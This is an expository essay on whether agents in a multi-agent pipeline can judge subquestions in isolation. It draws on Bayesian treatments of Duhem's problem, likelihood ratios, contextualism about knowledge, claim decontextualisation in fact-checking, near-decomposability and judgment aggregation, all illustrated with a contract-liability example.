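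The validity and breach agents both answer yes, so the pipeline finds the supplier liable, but an agent with all the evidence would put the chance of liability at one in ten. Neither agent has misjudged the documents it was given. The orchestrator may not have made an obvious mistake either, because the insurer's letter contains nothing specific about signatures or delivery dates, and the pipeline has no third file for evidence about the case as a whole.

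The refusal also removes the independence that made separating the questions look safe. Before E, learning of a breach would leave the credence in a valid contract at 0.70. After E, learning of a breach would lower that credence from 0.47 to about 0.21, since an insurer that refused a claim despite a clear breach probably saw a problem with the contract. Multiplying the two new credences would therefore give 0.22 for liability instead of 0.10.

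Copying the letter into both briefs would not fix the pipeline. The validity agent still hasn't seen the delivery records, so suppose it gives a breach an even chance. Given the contract papers and the letter, it is then about 56% confident that the contract is valid, so it still answers yes. The breach agent, which hasn't seen the contract papers, answers yes for the same reason, and the pipeline again finds the supplier liable. If the agents reported credences and the pipeline multiplied them, it would put liability at about 0.3, which is three times too high. Adjusting that figure for the letter would count the same evidence twice.

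### Dividing the blame

This example has the same structure as Duhem's problem. Evidence counts against a conjunction, and someone has to decide how much to lower their confidence in each part. Bayesians, who treat credences as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, think the problem has a solution. The earliest Bayesian treatment that Sober (2004) lists is a 1979 paper by Jon Dorling.

In Dorling's example, Newtonian theory, as Adams and Laplace applied it, implied that the Moon's motion should appear to speed up at a certain rate, but astronomers observed a different rate. The prediction also depended on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter. Suppose an astronomer begins 90% confident in the theory and 60% confident in the assumption, and treats them as independent. The observed rate is impossible if both are true. If the assumption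 is false, the observed rate has a probability of 5%, whether or not the theory is true. If the assumption is true and the theory is false, the probability is only 0.1%, because some unknown rival theory would have to produce exactly that rate.

On these numbers, Bayes' rule lowers the credence in the Newtonian theory from 90% to 89.7%, and the credence in the auxiliary assumption about tides from 60% to 0.3%. Someone who judged both without hearing about the anomaly would be off by 0.3 percentage points on the theory and by almost 60 on the assumption. Two premises in the same test can therefore differ greatly in how safely an agent can judge them in isolation.

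Gershman (2019) applies the Bayesian approach to ordinary human reasoning. Defending a central belief by blaming an auxiliary one can lead to a discovery, although psychologists have often treated it as a flaw. Astronomers discovered Neptune this way, when they attributed the irregular course of Uranus to an unseen planet rather than to an error in Newton's theory.

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. An observation can change your confidence in a hypothesis for reasons unrelated to whether it refutes the conjunction of that hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption. In his example, a brilliant but controversial scientist asserts a hypothesis and also predicts an observation, for reasons you don't know. If the observation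 occurs, you trust her more and so become more confident in the hypothesis, even if the observation also shows that the hypothesis and some auxiliary assumption can't both be true.

Strevens therefore separates out the effect of learning only that the hypothesis h and the auxiliary assumption a are not both true. The new credence in h is

P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a | h)),

where P(a | h) is the credence in a, supposing that h is true. With the figures from the lawsuit, this is 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.51, or about 0.41. The insurer's refusal makes liability unlikely without ruling it out, so it lowers the credence in a valid contract less far, to 0.47. If the two starting credences differ, the more credible hypothesis suffers less. With the Moon's starting figures of 90% and 60%, they would fall to about 78% and 13%.

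Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that a Bayesian reconstruction of Duhem's problem does not help to show which hypothesis a scientist ought to reject. The Moon example shows why someone might say so. The verdict depends heavily on the 5% and the 0.1%, and an astronomer who disagreed about those numbers could reach a different verdict. A pipeline has a further difficulty, because how far p should fall depends on the credence in q, which the validity agent doesn't know. Dividing the blame by Bayes' rule requires all the numbers, and perhaps no single agent in a pipeline has them.

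### Reporting likelihood ratios

One remedy is to ask each agent for a likelihood ratio, for example, instead of a verdict. This ratio is how many times more probable the agent's evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. Whoever assembles the answer could then calculate it using these ratios.

In the lawsuit, suppose the assembler starts with a credence of 0.5 in a valid contract and 0.5 in a breach. The validity agent reports that the contract papers are 7/3 times as probable if the contract is valid. The breach agent reports the same ratio for the delivery records. A third agent, which has only the insurer's letter, reports a ratio of 1/9 for liability. The assembler gives each combination of answers a weight by multiplying the relevant figures:

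- valid contract and breach: 7 × 7 × 1 = 49
- valid contract, no breach: 7 × 3 × 9 = 189
- no valid contract, breach: 3 × 7 × 9 = 189
- neither: 3 × 3 × 9 = 81

The weights add up to 508. The credence in liability is therefore 49/508, or about 0.10, and the credence in a valid contract is 238/508, or about 0.47. Someone who had read all the papers would have exactly these credences, although no agent saw more than one set.

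The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general method of this kind, called belief propagation, in the 1980s. It represents a problem as a network in which each variable exchanges numerical messages with its neighbours. Here the message that "valid contract" receives from the rest of the network is a likelihood ratio. If the contract is valid, the claim has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, so the relative probability of the refusal is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4. If there is no contract, the claim is certainly bad, and the relative probability is 9. Dividing 3.4 by 9 gives a ratio of about 0.38. Multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by this ratio gives odds of about 0.88 to 1, or a credence of 0.47.

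The agents' credences still depend on context. The validity agent would give 70% alone and 47% with the whole file. But the ratio it reports stays the same, because the delivery records and the letter don't affect how strongly the contract papers favour a valid contract. The remedy is to ask each agent for the part of its judgment that doesn't depend on the rest of the case. This is harder for the agent, which has to estimate how probable its papers would be if the proposition were false, as well as decide whether the proposition is true. The orchestrator also still has to notice the letter and give it to an agent.

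### Two questions and one instrument

Sometimes the likelihood ratio itself depends on the rest of the case. Suppose the supplier delivered two batches of parts, and the pipeline has to determine whether each batch met the specification. Let p be "the first batch met the specification" and q be "the second batch met the specification". Each has a prior credence of 0.5, and the two are independent. The buyer tested both batches with the same gauge. The gauge worked with probability 0.8, in which case every reading was correct. Otherwise it was jammed and always showed "yes".

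An agent reads that the first batch got a "yes", and its brief includes everything known about the gauge before the tests. A sound batch always gets a "yes". An unsound batch gets one only if the gauge had jammed, which has a probability of 0.2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, and the credence in p rises to 5/6, or about 0.83.

If the agent also learned that the second batch got a "yes", its credence in p would fall to 0.75, because a second "yes" makes a jammed gauge more likely. A "no" would raise its credence to 1, because a jammed gauge never shows "no". The second reading will be "yes" two times in three and "no" one time in three, so the isolated credence of 0.83 is the weighted average of 0.75 and 1. It is the best estimate available from one reading, but an agent with both readings would never hold it.

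Reporting likelihood ratios doesn't help here. The agent reports 5, but the correct ratio is 3 if the other reading was "yes" and infinite if it was "no". An assembler who receives a 5 from each agent will treat the two readings as separate pieces of evidence. With only two batches the error is small. It grows as the pipeline asks more questions that depend on the same gauge:

| Batches tested, all "yes" | Credence in each batch, given all readings | Credence that all are sound, given all readings | The same, from the isolated reports |
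|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.5% | 16% |

With three batches, the pipeline would conclude that all of them were probably sound, though given all three readings this is more likely false than true. With ten batches, the readings make it almost certain that the gauge had jammed, so they contain almost no information about the parts. Yet each of the ten agents would still report 83% credence that its own batch was sound.

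The solution is to ask separately whether the gauge worked. Each agent then reports what its reading shows in either case. A "yes" proves that the batch was sound if the gauge worked, and proves nothing about the batch if the gauge had jammed. A working gauge shows "yes" half the time and a jammed one always does, so each "yes" also halves the odds that the gauge worked. The assembler starts with odds of 4 to 1, and two passes reduce them to 1 to 1. The credence in p is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the credence that both batches were sound is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, both of which are correct.

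In Pearl's method, the gauge becomes another variable in the network, connected to both readings. The method gives exact results only if the network has no loops. Adding the conclusion "both batches were sound" creates a loop, because it connects two batches that are already connected through the gauge. The standard solution is to do the calculation once assuming the gauge worked and once assuming it had jammed, then average the results, as above.

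Some critics of the Bayesian approach also recommend examining auxiliary assumptions separately. Mayo argues that error statistics, her preferred approach, lets scientists test auxiliary hypotheses as a separate task. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), which defends a method descended from Karl Popper's, argues that scientists can measure how well an auxiliary hypothesis has stood up to tests and use the result to guide what they do. A buyer could likewise check the gauge against a part already known to be faulty.

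Not every auxiliary assumption needs this treatment. If only one subquestion depends on an assumption, the agent that judges it can allow for the uncertainty in its answer, as the agent with a single batch correctly does. But an assumption that several subquestions share can be dangerous even when everyone is nearly sure of it. Suppose the chance of a jammed gauge were 0.1%. After ten passes, the isolated reports would together imply a 99% chance that all ten batches were sound. The correct figure is about 49%, because ten sound batches in a row were about as improbable beforehand as a jammed gauge.

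The holist's objection therefore still applies after the Bayesian repairs, but in a narrower form. The assembler can handle a shared assumption correctly once it is on the list of questions, but someone has to put it there. Duhem stopped listing Wiener's assumptions because there were too many, and if Fodor is right, the one that matters could come from anywhere. An orchestrator that reads the whole file may notice that every reading came from the same gauge, and can then ask whether a proposed set of briefs screens off the rest of the problem. The agents can't do this, since each has seen only one reading.

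## The objection that a question changes when its context is removed

An agent can have every document that bears on its subquestion and still give an answer that the pipeline can't use, because it may correctly answer a different question from the one the orchestrator had in mind, or apply a different standard for saying yes. This problem differs from the holist's objection, which was about missing evidence. Judge 2's two readings of "breach" were an example, since more delivery records would not have settled which one the court meant.

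### Who counts as "everyone"

Suppose the supplier argues that the buyer accepted a later delivery date. The orchestrator gives an agent the minutes of the buyer's board meeting and asks, "Did everyone agree to the new date?" According to the minutes, three directors attended, all three voted for the change, and the fourth was abroad. The agent answers yes, which is true of the directors who attended. But under the contract, a change needs the consent of all four directors. If the agent had read that clause, it would have taken "everyone" to mean the whole board and answered no. The clause settles which people the question is about but adds no evidence about how anyone voted.

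Context determines what words like "she" or "the meeting" refer to, and which people or things a word like "everyone" covers (linguists call this its domain). An agent that reads "Did she agree?" without context can see that it doesn't know who "she" is, but "Did everyone agree?" looks complete, so the agent may guess who "everyone" covers without realising it. Ambiguous quotations caused problems in Ought's experiment with movie reviews, and AI agents also misunderstand one another's briefs.

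### Words that need a standard

Whether something is "reasonable", "safe" or "material" depends on the standard used to judge it. In the contract case, the defendant is liable only for a material breach. A two-day delay hardly matters to a buyer with six weeks of stock, but it may be material to one whose production line stops without the parts. An agent that sees only the delivery records knows how long the delay was, but it has to supply the standard itself, and will probably use the one for an ordinary sale.

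Safety engineers can record such conditions in an assurance argument, which sets out why a system is safe enough, with smaller claims supporting larger ones. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes how an engineer can attach a context to a claim. The claim then holds only in that context, and so does any larger claim that rests on it. For example, if the brakes are safe on dry roads and the tyres are safe below 100 km/h, the engineer can conclude only that both are safe on dry roads below 100 km/h. A pipeline that passed on only a "yes" for each claim would lose both conditions.

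The engineer can also remove a condition by averaging over it. Suppose the road is dry 90% of the time, and the brakes work with probability 0.99 on dry roads and 0.8 on wet ones. The brakes' overall chance of working is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.97. The engineer must then drop the condition, so that nobody further up the argument allows for wet roads a second time.

### What depends on the answer

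People sometimes answer the same question differently when more depends on it. Philosophers have argued about this mostly over the word "know", using a pair of cases from Keith DeRose. A man is deciding whether to deposit a cheque on Friday or wait until Saturday. His evidence that the bank opens on Saturdays is that it was open on a Saturday morning two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, it seems true to say that he knows the bank will be open, but if a mistake would be disastrous, it seems true to say that he doesn't. *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards* points out that his evidence is the same in both cases.

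DeRose, a contextualist, holds that the standard S must meet for "S knows that P" to be true varies with the context in which someone says it, according to a definition quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* says the typical contextualist thinks the standard rises when the speaker has more at stake or when sceptical doubts become prominent. On this view, the two remarks about the bank don't contradict each other, just as "it's raining here" can be true in one town and false in another.

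Defenders of pragmatic encroachment think that "know" means the same in every conversation, but that whether a person knows something depends partly on that person's practical situation. Jason Stanley holds one version of this view. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend another, arguing from the premise that if you know something, you can rely on it when deciding what to do. McKenna argues that a version of contextualism does better than Stanley's view when the speaker and the person spoken about have different interests. Suppose a court asks whether the supplier's clerk knew that the parts would be late. Little depended on this for the clerk, but a great deal depends on it for the court. Typical contextualists would consider the court's stakes, while Stanley would consider the clerk's.

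Other philosophers say that stakes change only how people should act. On their view, the man knows in both cases that the bank will be open, but when a mistake would be disastrous, he should check anyway, and saying only "I know" would be misleading. DeRose replies that they have to explain how the difference arises and can't just attribute it to what is appropriate to say.

The cases are also in dispute. Kent Bach and Jennifer Nagel question whether the man would stay as confident when the stakes rise. In *Against Contextualism*, Gage (2013) thinks DeRose has a reasonable reply to Bach and Nagel but tries to extend their criticism. Schaffer and Knobe (2012) review experiments that challenge the assumption that ordinary speakers change their answers as the stakes rise. They propose instead that knowledge is contrastive, meaning that a person knows one thing rather than some particular alternative.

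These views disagree about what goes wrong when an agent doesn't know the stakes. If DeRose is right, the question about the clerk means something different without its context. If Stanley is right, the question keeps its meaning, but the brief leaves out a relevant fact about the clerk. If stakes affect only action, the agent may still answer differently, because answering is an action with consequences. If Bach and Nagel are right, the stakes may also change the agent's credence, so asking for a credence instead of a yes or no would not remove the problem.

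Expected costs explain why the agent with the smudged delivery note changed its answer while staying 70% confident that the parts were late. The expected cost of an answer is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of that mistake. Suppose first that a mistake in either direction would cost £10,000, and then that a wrong "yes" would instead bankrupt the supplier and cost £40,000.

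| | Expected cost of "yes" | Expected cost of "no" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake costs £10,000 | 0.3 × £10,000 = £3,000 | 0.7 × £10,000 = £7,000 | Yes |
| A wrong "yes" costs £40,000 | 0.3 × £40,000 = £12,000 | 0.7 × £10,000 = £7,000 | No |

In general, "yes" has the lower expected cost when the credence is above

cost of a wrong "yes" / (cost of a wrong "yes" + cost of a wrong "no").

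This threshold is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second. It depends on the ratio of the two costs, so it would not change if both mistakes became ten times as expensive. But higher stakes can make it worth paying to check. If an expert could settle the date for £5,000, the agent in the first case should answer without one, because the expected cost of a mistake is £3,000. If both costs were ten times as high, that would rise to £30,000 and the agent should pay for the expert. An agent that sees only the delivery note doesn't know any of these costs. If it says yes to whatever is more likely than not, it is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

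### Rewriting the question

The obvious reply is that the orchestrator should put the context into the question. It could ask whether all four directors consented, whether the delay stopped the buyer's production, or whether the probability that the parts were late is at least 80%. The last question has the added advantage of accounting for the supplier's bankruptcy without mentioning it, so the agent has no reason to feel sorry for anyone.

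Researchers in language technology call this kind of rewriting decontextualisation. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined it for sentences. The new sentence must make sense on its own and be true in the same circumstances as the original was in its context. For instance, "in all fights" in an article about a martial arts league becomes "in all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship". They assumed that the time, place and culture stay the same, so a phrase like "thus far" needs no rewriting.

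Twenty-eight paid annotators rewrote Wikipedia sentences to make them stand alone. In the training set of 11,290 sentences, 31% could already stand alone, 60% needed editing, and the annotators judged that minor edits could not make the other 9% stand alone. A pilot study had found news and literary text much harder than Wikipedia. In a sample of 100 sentences, two of the researchers judged that a language model had rewritten 67.5% sufficiently and correctly, and that the annotators, who could see the whole article, had done so for 78.5%.

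Fact-checkers of machine-written text now widely use the technique of splitting a long answer into short claims, checking each against documents, and counting how many are supported. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, describe how this can fail. A biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson says that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the checker sees only her name, a page about a different Ann Jansson could appear to confirm the claim.

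The rewriter can also add too much. If the claim includes the footballer's date of birth, the checker may reject a document that supports everything else but omits the date. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a rewritten claim to identify its subject while adding as little as possible. They tested this on 812 claims by generating articles that supported the original claim but left out a detail the rewriter had added. Unnecessary details caused the checker to reject 1.7% of the claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a looser one.

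They also took 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a document about the right person. Rewriting the claims raised accuracy from 68.7% to between 73.4% and 76.2%, depending on the method, so most of the errors remained. No method was right more than 39% of the time on the claims that people had marked as unsupported.

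One explanation is that the checker can no longer tell which part of a rewritten claim it should check. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, give the example of "He was a director", which a rewriter might turn into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The new claim is false, even though Tarantino is a director. They gave the checker the short claim together with a stand-alone rewrite of the sentence it came from. On biographies by 12 language models, the checker accepted 44.6% of one set of claims without that sentence and 61.5% of the same claims with it. A higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily more accurate, and the checker was a small model. But because the claims were identical, at least about one verdict in six must have depended on the extra sentence and the prompt that presented it.

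### How often missing context reverses a verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that missing context matters to a fact-checker only if adding it would change the verdict. Their test is close to the definition of context invariance. A language model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, the system searches for evidence on both versions, and the researchers compare the verdicts. They applied this test to claims from 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot.

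The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the search engine and the method of extracting claims. Some of these differences may come from the search results rather than a change in meaning.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Two of its authors read 410 extracted claims and found that only 13, or 3.2%, needed their surroundings to make sense. The texts were different, but so was the test, since these readers judged the claims by inspection. Metropolitansky and Larson explain why that can mislead. In one example, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim reads well alone, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulating healthcare and mark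 it false, and only then would anyone notice the missing context. Conversely, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped Bush to the presidency looks incomplete, but it is clear without context because only one court fits.

A system can also keep the parts separate and consult the whole before giving a verdict. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small language models split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. This was less accurate than asking about the whole claim directly in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and more accurate in the other two. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, then rose to 78.7% when the model checked the evidence against the full claim. Across the ten combinations, this check recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy. Dey and Collomosse attribute the loss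 more to the rigid list of six slots than to splitting itself.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches the context to a claim as separate labels. For example, the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million is labelled as of 2026 and excluding overseas departments. An older method, RefChecker, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as a claim of its own, without the year or the exclusion. In TriQua, a wrong year counts as one error and leaves the rest of the claim intact. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human ratings by 0.082 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker. Keeping the context therefore made little difference to the overall score on simple biographies.

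### True claims that mislead together

Even if every claim were rewritten perfectly, that would not catch a text that misleads through its arrangement. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell them as if they had happened in the new order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and afterwards they break up and she goes out with John. In the false version, she goes out with John first, and this seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

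The scores measure how well each method rated true summaries above false ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A method that checked claims one at a time with GPT-4o mini scored 50.45. The same model scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text, and a new method that also compared the order of events scored 65.25. Newer models would probably do better with the whole text. But if every claim in a false summary is true on its own and none mentions the order of events, even a perfect checker of single claims can't tell that summary from the true one.

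Context invariance can hold in this example, since each claim is true whether the checker sees it alone or with the rest of the text. The mistake is in the rule for combining the answers, which treats a text as accurate if all its claims are. The three judges could use a legal doctrine to decide liability from the premises, but fact-checkers have no such doctrine. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees a claim will stay true when split. It adds that even a method that preserved truth might lose what the text implies.

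An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally stating it. Choi and colleagues deliberately left implicatures out of their definition. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence saying that John had a fight with Marilyn and broke up with her. If he had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though it is compatible with the facts.

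Checking the order of events, like asking whether the gauge worked, adds a question that the original list lacked. That check does not help with omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that are factually correct but mislead by leaving things out. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw a claim and a brief account of its context could often tell how readers would interpret it and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it misled because of something the author had omitted.

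### Whether anyone can finish the rewriting

An orchestrator has to read widely to rewrite a question, but it doesn't always have to judge the case. It can find the clause about the four directors and use it to replace "everyone" without judging whether the directors consented. Likewise, someone who knows how bad each mistake would be can set a threshold of 80% without knowing when the parts arrived. In these examples, one agent can decide what the question means and another can answer it.

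Standards are harder to separate from the answer. If the orchestrator replaces "Was the delay material?" with "Was the delay longer than one day?", it has already decided most of what was in dispute on its own, and the agent only has to compare two dates. If several agents then vote on the new question, their votes don't test the orchestrator's decision. The orchestrator could avoid this by keeping the word "material" and including the papers on what the buyer needed the parts for, but the brief would then come closer to containing the whole file.

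Adding context also has no obvious stopping point. "All four directors" could mean the directors when the parties signed or when they changed the date. Choi and colleagues stopped by assuming a shared background, and Metropolitansky and Larson would stop once more context no longer changes the verdict. The second rule is better for a pipeline, but applying it to a given question requires knowing the verdict with the context included, and a designer who had that verdict would not need the isolated one. The rule is more useful for testing a sample of questions, because the designer can learn which kinds of omission change answers and tell the orchestrator to look for them.

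The agents can report some of the gaps themselves. Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, labels a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" if readers would probably not agree on what it means, and the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows the answer "Cannot be decontextualized". This should work for "Did she agree?", because the question doesn't identify "she". It is less likely to work for "Did everyone agree?" or for the claim about John Smith, because the agent can judge them as written and nothing in the wording shows that the original meaning was different.

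## The view that independence depends on how the problem is divided

Both objections rest on failures of particular briefs, such as the one that omitted the email about the delivery date and the one that omitted the contract clause about the directors. An intermediate position therefore treats context invariance as a property of a particular division of a problem and its briefs. On this view, there is no general answer to whether a group can judge premises separately, but people can say what makes some divisions work better than others.

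### Nearly decomposable systems

The social scientist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect good divisions to exist. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that they consist of parts whose elements interact strongly with one another but only weakly with elements of other parts.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, temperatures within each room even out in hours, while differences between rooms last for days.

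An invented example shows how much "nearly" allows. Two rooms have two cubicles each. The cubicles in the first room start at 10 and 20 degrees, and those in the second start at 20 and 30. Each cubicle's temperature moves towards that of the other cubicle in its room at an hourly rate equal to the difference between them, and towards that of one neighbouring cubicle in the other room at an hourly rate of 1% of the difference. Someone who ignores the second room will predict that the first settles at 15 degrees. That prediction is nearly right after three hours, when both cubicles in the first room are at about 15.3 degrees, but badly wrong after 200 hours, when they are at 19.9.

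An observer can therefore ignore the other parts over a short period, but needs a summary of them over a long one. For example, someone who knows the average temperature of each room can predict both later averages without reading the separate thermometers. Similarly, the breach agent's brief may need to include only the final agreed delivery date from the validity file, not the letters in which the parties settled it.

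If a problem is nearly decomposable, judging a subquestion without its context should change a reported credence only slightly, but even a small change can reverse a yes-or-no verdict. Similarly, an error of 0.3 degrees hardly matters to someone who wants to know how warm a room is, but it can change the answer to "Is it above 15.2 degrees?"

Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, and that the fraction shrinks as we require weaker links between the parts. But he thinks they are common in nature. In an economy, for instance, the price of a good depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall averages. He makes an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his picture of society "significantly incomplete" by the standards of later complexity theory.

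Simon's argument is about how parts affect one another, while a pipeline depends on how facts about one part provide evidence about another. Suppose a perfectly insulating wall separates two rooms, and a caretaker reports heating exactly one of them overnight. Learning that the first room is cold would show that the second is warm, even though no heat passed between them. The insurer's letter linked validity and breach in much the same way.

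### Dietrich's relevance relation

In voting theory, Dietrich's *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (2015) uses a relation of relevance between propositions to describe which parts of a problem belong together. One proposition is relevant to another if people's judgments on the first matter for the group's verdict on the second. Under his axiom, the independence of irrelevant propositions, the group's verdict on a proposition may depend only on members' judgments on the propositions relevant to it.

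Proposition-wise independence is the special case in which each proposition is relevant only to itself. If every proposition is relevant to every other, the axiom imposes no constraint. The premise-based procedure lies between these extremes because it treats validity and breach as relevant to liability but not to each other.

Relevance can also mean that one proposition is a reason for or against another. If no chain of reasons leads back to its own starting point, the propositions form what Dietrich calls a priority graph. Under a priority rule, the group works through this graph, starting with the propositions that have no reasons for or against them. At each later proposition, the group checks whether its earlier verdicts on the relevant propositions imply an answer. If they do, it adopts that answer; otherwise, it votes.

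Suppose the parts were due on 5 March, and the supplier claims that the buyer extended the deadline to 15 March. The smudged delivery note could say 4 March or 8 March. If the buyer extended the deadline, the parts were on time whichever date is correct, so the court must settle the extension before it turns to lateness. Three judges hold these views:

| | Deadline extended? | Date of arrival | Parts late? | Late if the deadline was 5 March? |
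|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | 8 March | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | 8 March | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | 4 March | No | No |
| Majority | No | 8 March | No | Yes |

Under a priority rule with majority voting, the court first rejects the extension by two votes to one. This leaves open whether the parts were late, so the court votes again and finds by two to one that they were on time. If it had accepted the extension, it would have reached the same finding without a second vote.

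But Judge 1 voted "not late" only because of the extension, which the court had just rejected. If the second question had been "Given that the deadline was 5 March, were the parts late?", Judge 1 would have said yes, and the court would have found the parts late. Adding the date of arrival to the graph as another premise would have had the same effect, because the majority accepts that the parts arrived on 8 March and rejects the extension, which together imply that they were late.

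Dietrich proves that priority rules always give consistent and complete verdicts if two conditions hold. Whatever is relevant to a premise must also be relevant to the conclusions drawn from it, and separate branches of the graph must not constrain each other logically, except through propositions they share. A single chain like this one always meets both conditions. But "late" and "not late" are each consistent with rejecting the extension, so the theorem doesn't determine which question the court should ask. Dietrich also shows that replacing proposition-wise independence with the weaker axiom often still leads to rules that give one member dictatorial powers.

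The relevance relation determines which judgments the group's verdict depends on. It doesn't limit what a judge may read before voting, and each judge in Dietrich's model submits judgments on the whole agenda. To apply the relation to a pipeline, a designer has to add a rule for what each brief contains, such as the earlier verdicts on relevant propositions and the evidence for the question itself. The designer also needs a reason beyond the relation itself to believe that such a brief is enough.

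### Screening off as a test

Probability theory has a test for whether a brief contains enough evidence. Let q be the subquestion, B the brief and W the rest of the problem. The brief screens off the rest if

P(q | B, W = w) = P(q | B)

for every possible content w of the rest that the brief leaves open. In words, once someone has taken the brief into account, nothing in the other files could change their credence in q. The condition covers every possible w because an orchestrator usually writes a brief before anyone knows how the other subquestions will turn out.

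Screening off is a relation between bodies of evidence, while context invariance is a property of an agent. If a brief screens off the other files, an agent will be context-invariant provided it weighs evidence correctly, and reads the question and applies its standard for saying yes in the same way with or without those files. An agent can also be invariant without screening off. For instance, if it says yes to anything it thinks is more than 50% likely, it will give the same answer even if the other files would lower its credence from 90% to 70%.

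A lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger theorem, passes the test almost by definition. "The square of x is greater than x" is true if x is greater than 1 and false if x is one half. If the theorem concerns only numbers greater than 1, the brief must include that hypothesis, but nothing else in the theorem can affect whether the lemma is true.

A mathematician who can't yet prove a lemma may still learn something from its context. If the lemma would imply a result that most experts think is false, she should become less confident in the lemma, so its statement alone doesn't give her all the relevant evidence. An agent checking a complete written proof doesn't need that context, because the proof and its stated assumptions determine whether each step follows. A designer can therefore make a subquestion safer to isolate by asking whether a proof is valid instead of whether a claim is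 true.

### A million steps without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which each step needs very little context. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves, and gave each move to a separate agent.

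Each brief contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The previous move presumably matters because a common strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk and moving another one. With those three things, an agent doesn't need the half million moves that came before. Each agent returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the next agent's brief.

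The researchers ran a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, several times on each step, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p, errors are independent, and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the leading answer after a margin of k votes is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 0.1% per vote, taking one vote per step would almost certainly produce an error somewhere in a million steps. Requiring a margin of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting every step right, and a margin of three gives 99.9%. The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to go wrong together. It completed the puzzle without error, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

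This shows that isolated judgments can be extremely reliable when the brief contains enough information. It does not directly test context invariance, because nobody asked the same agents to choose each move with all the earlier ones in view. In earlier experiments the paper cites, models that wrote out the whole solution in a single response nearly always failed beyond five or six disks. The extra text may have made the models less accurate even though it was irrelevant to the next move.

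An isolated agent can also do worse than one that sees more, even if its brief contains everything it needs. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty cell. As in Towers of Hanoi, the rules, a strategy and the current board are enough to determine a correct move. But OpenAI's o4-mini repeatedly made the same mistake at a few hard steps, typically dropping one checker from a long row of the same colour when it wrote out the new board. Voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share. With voting on isolated steps, the model solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13.

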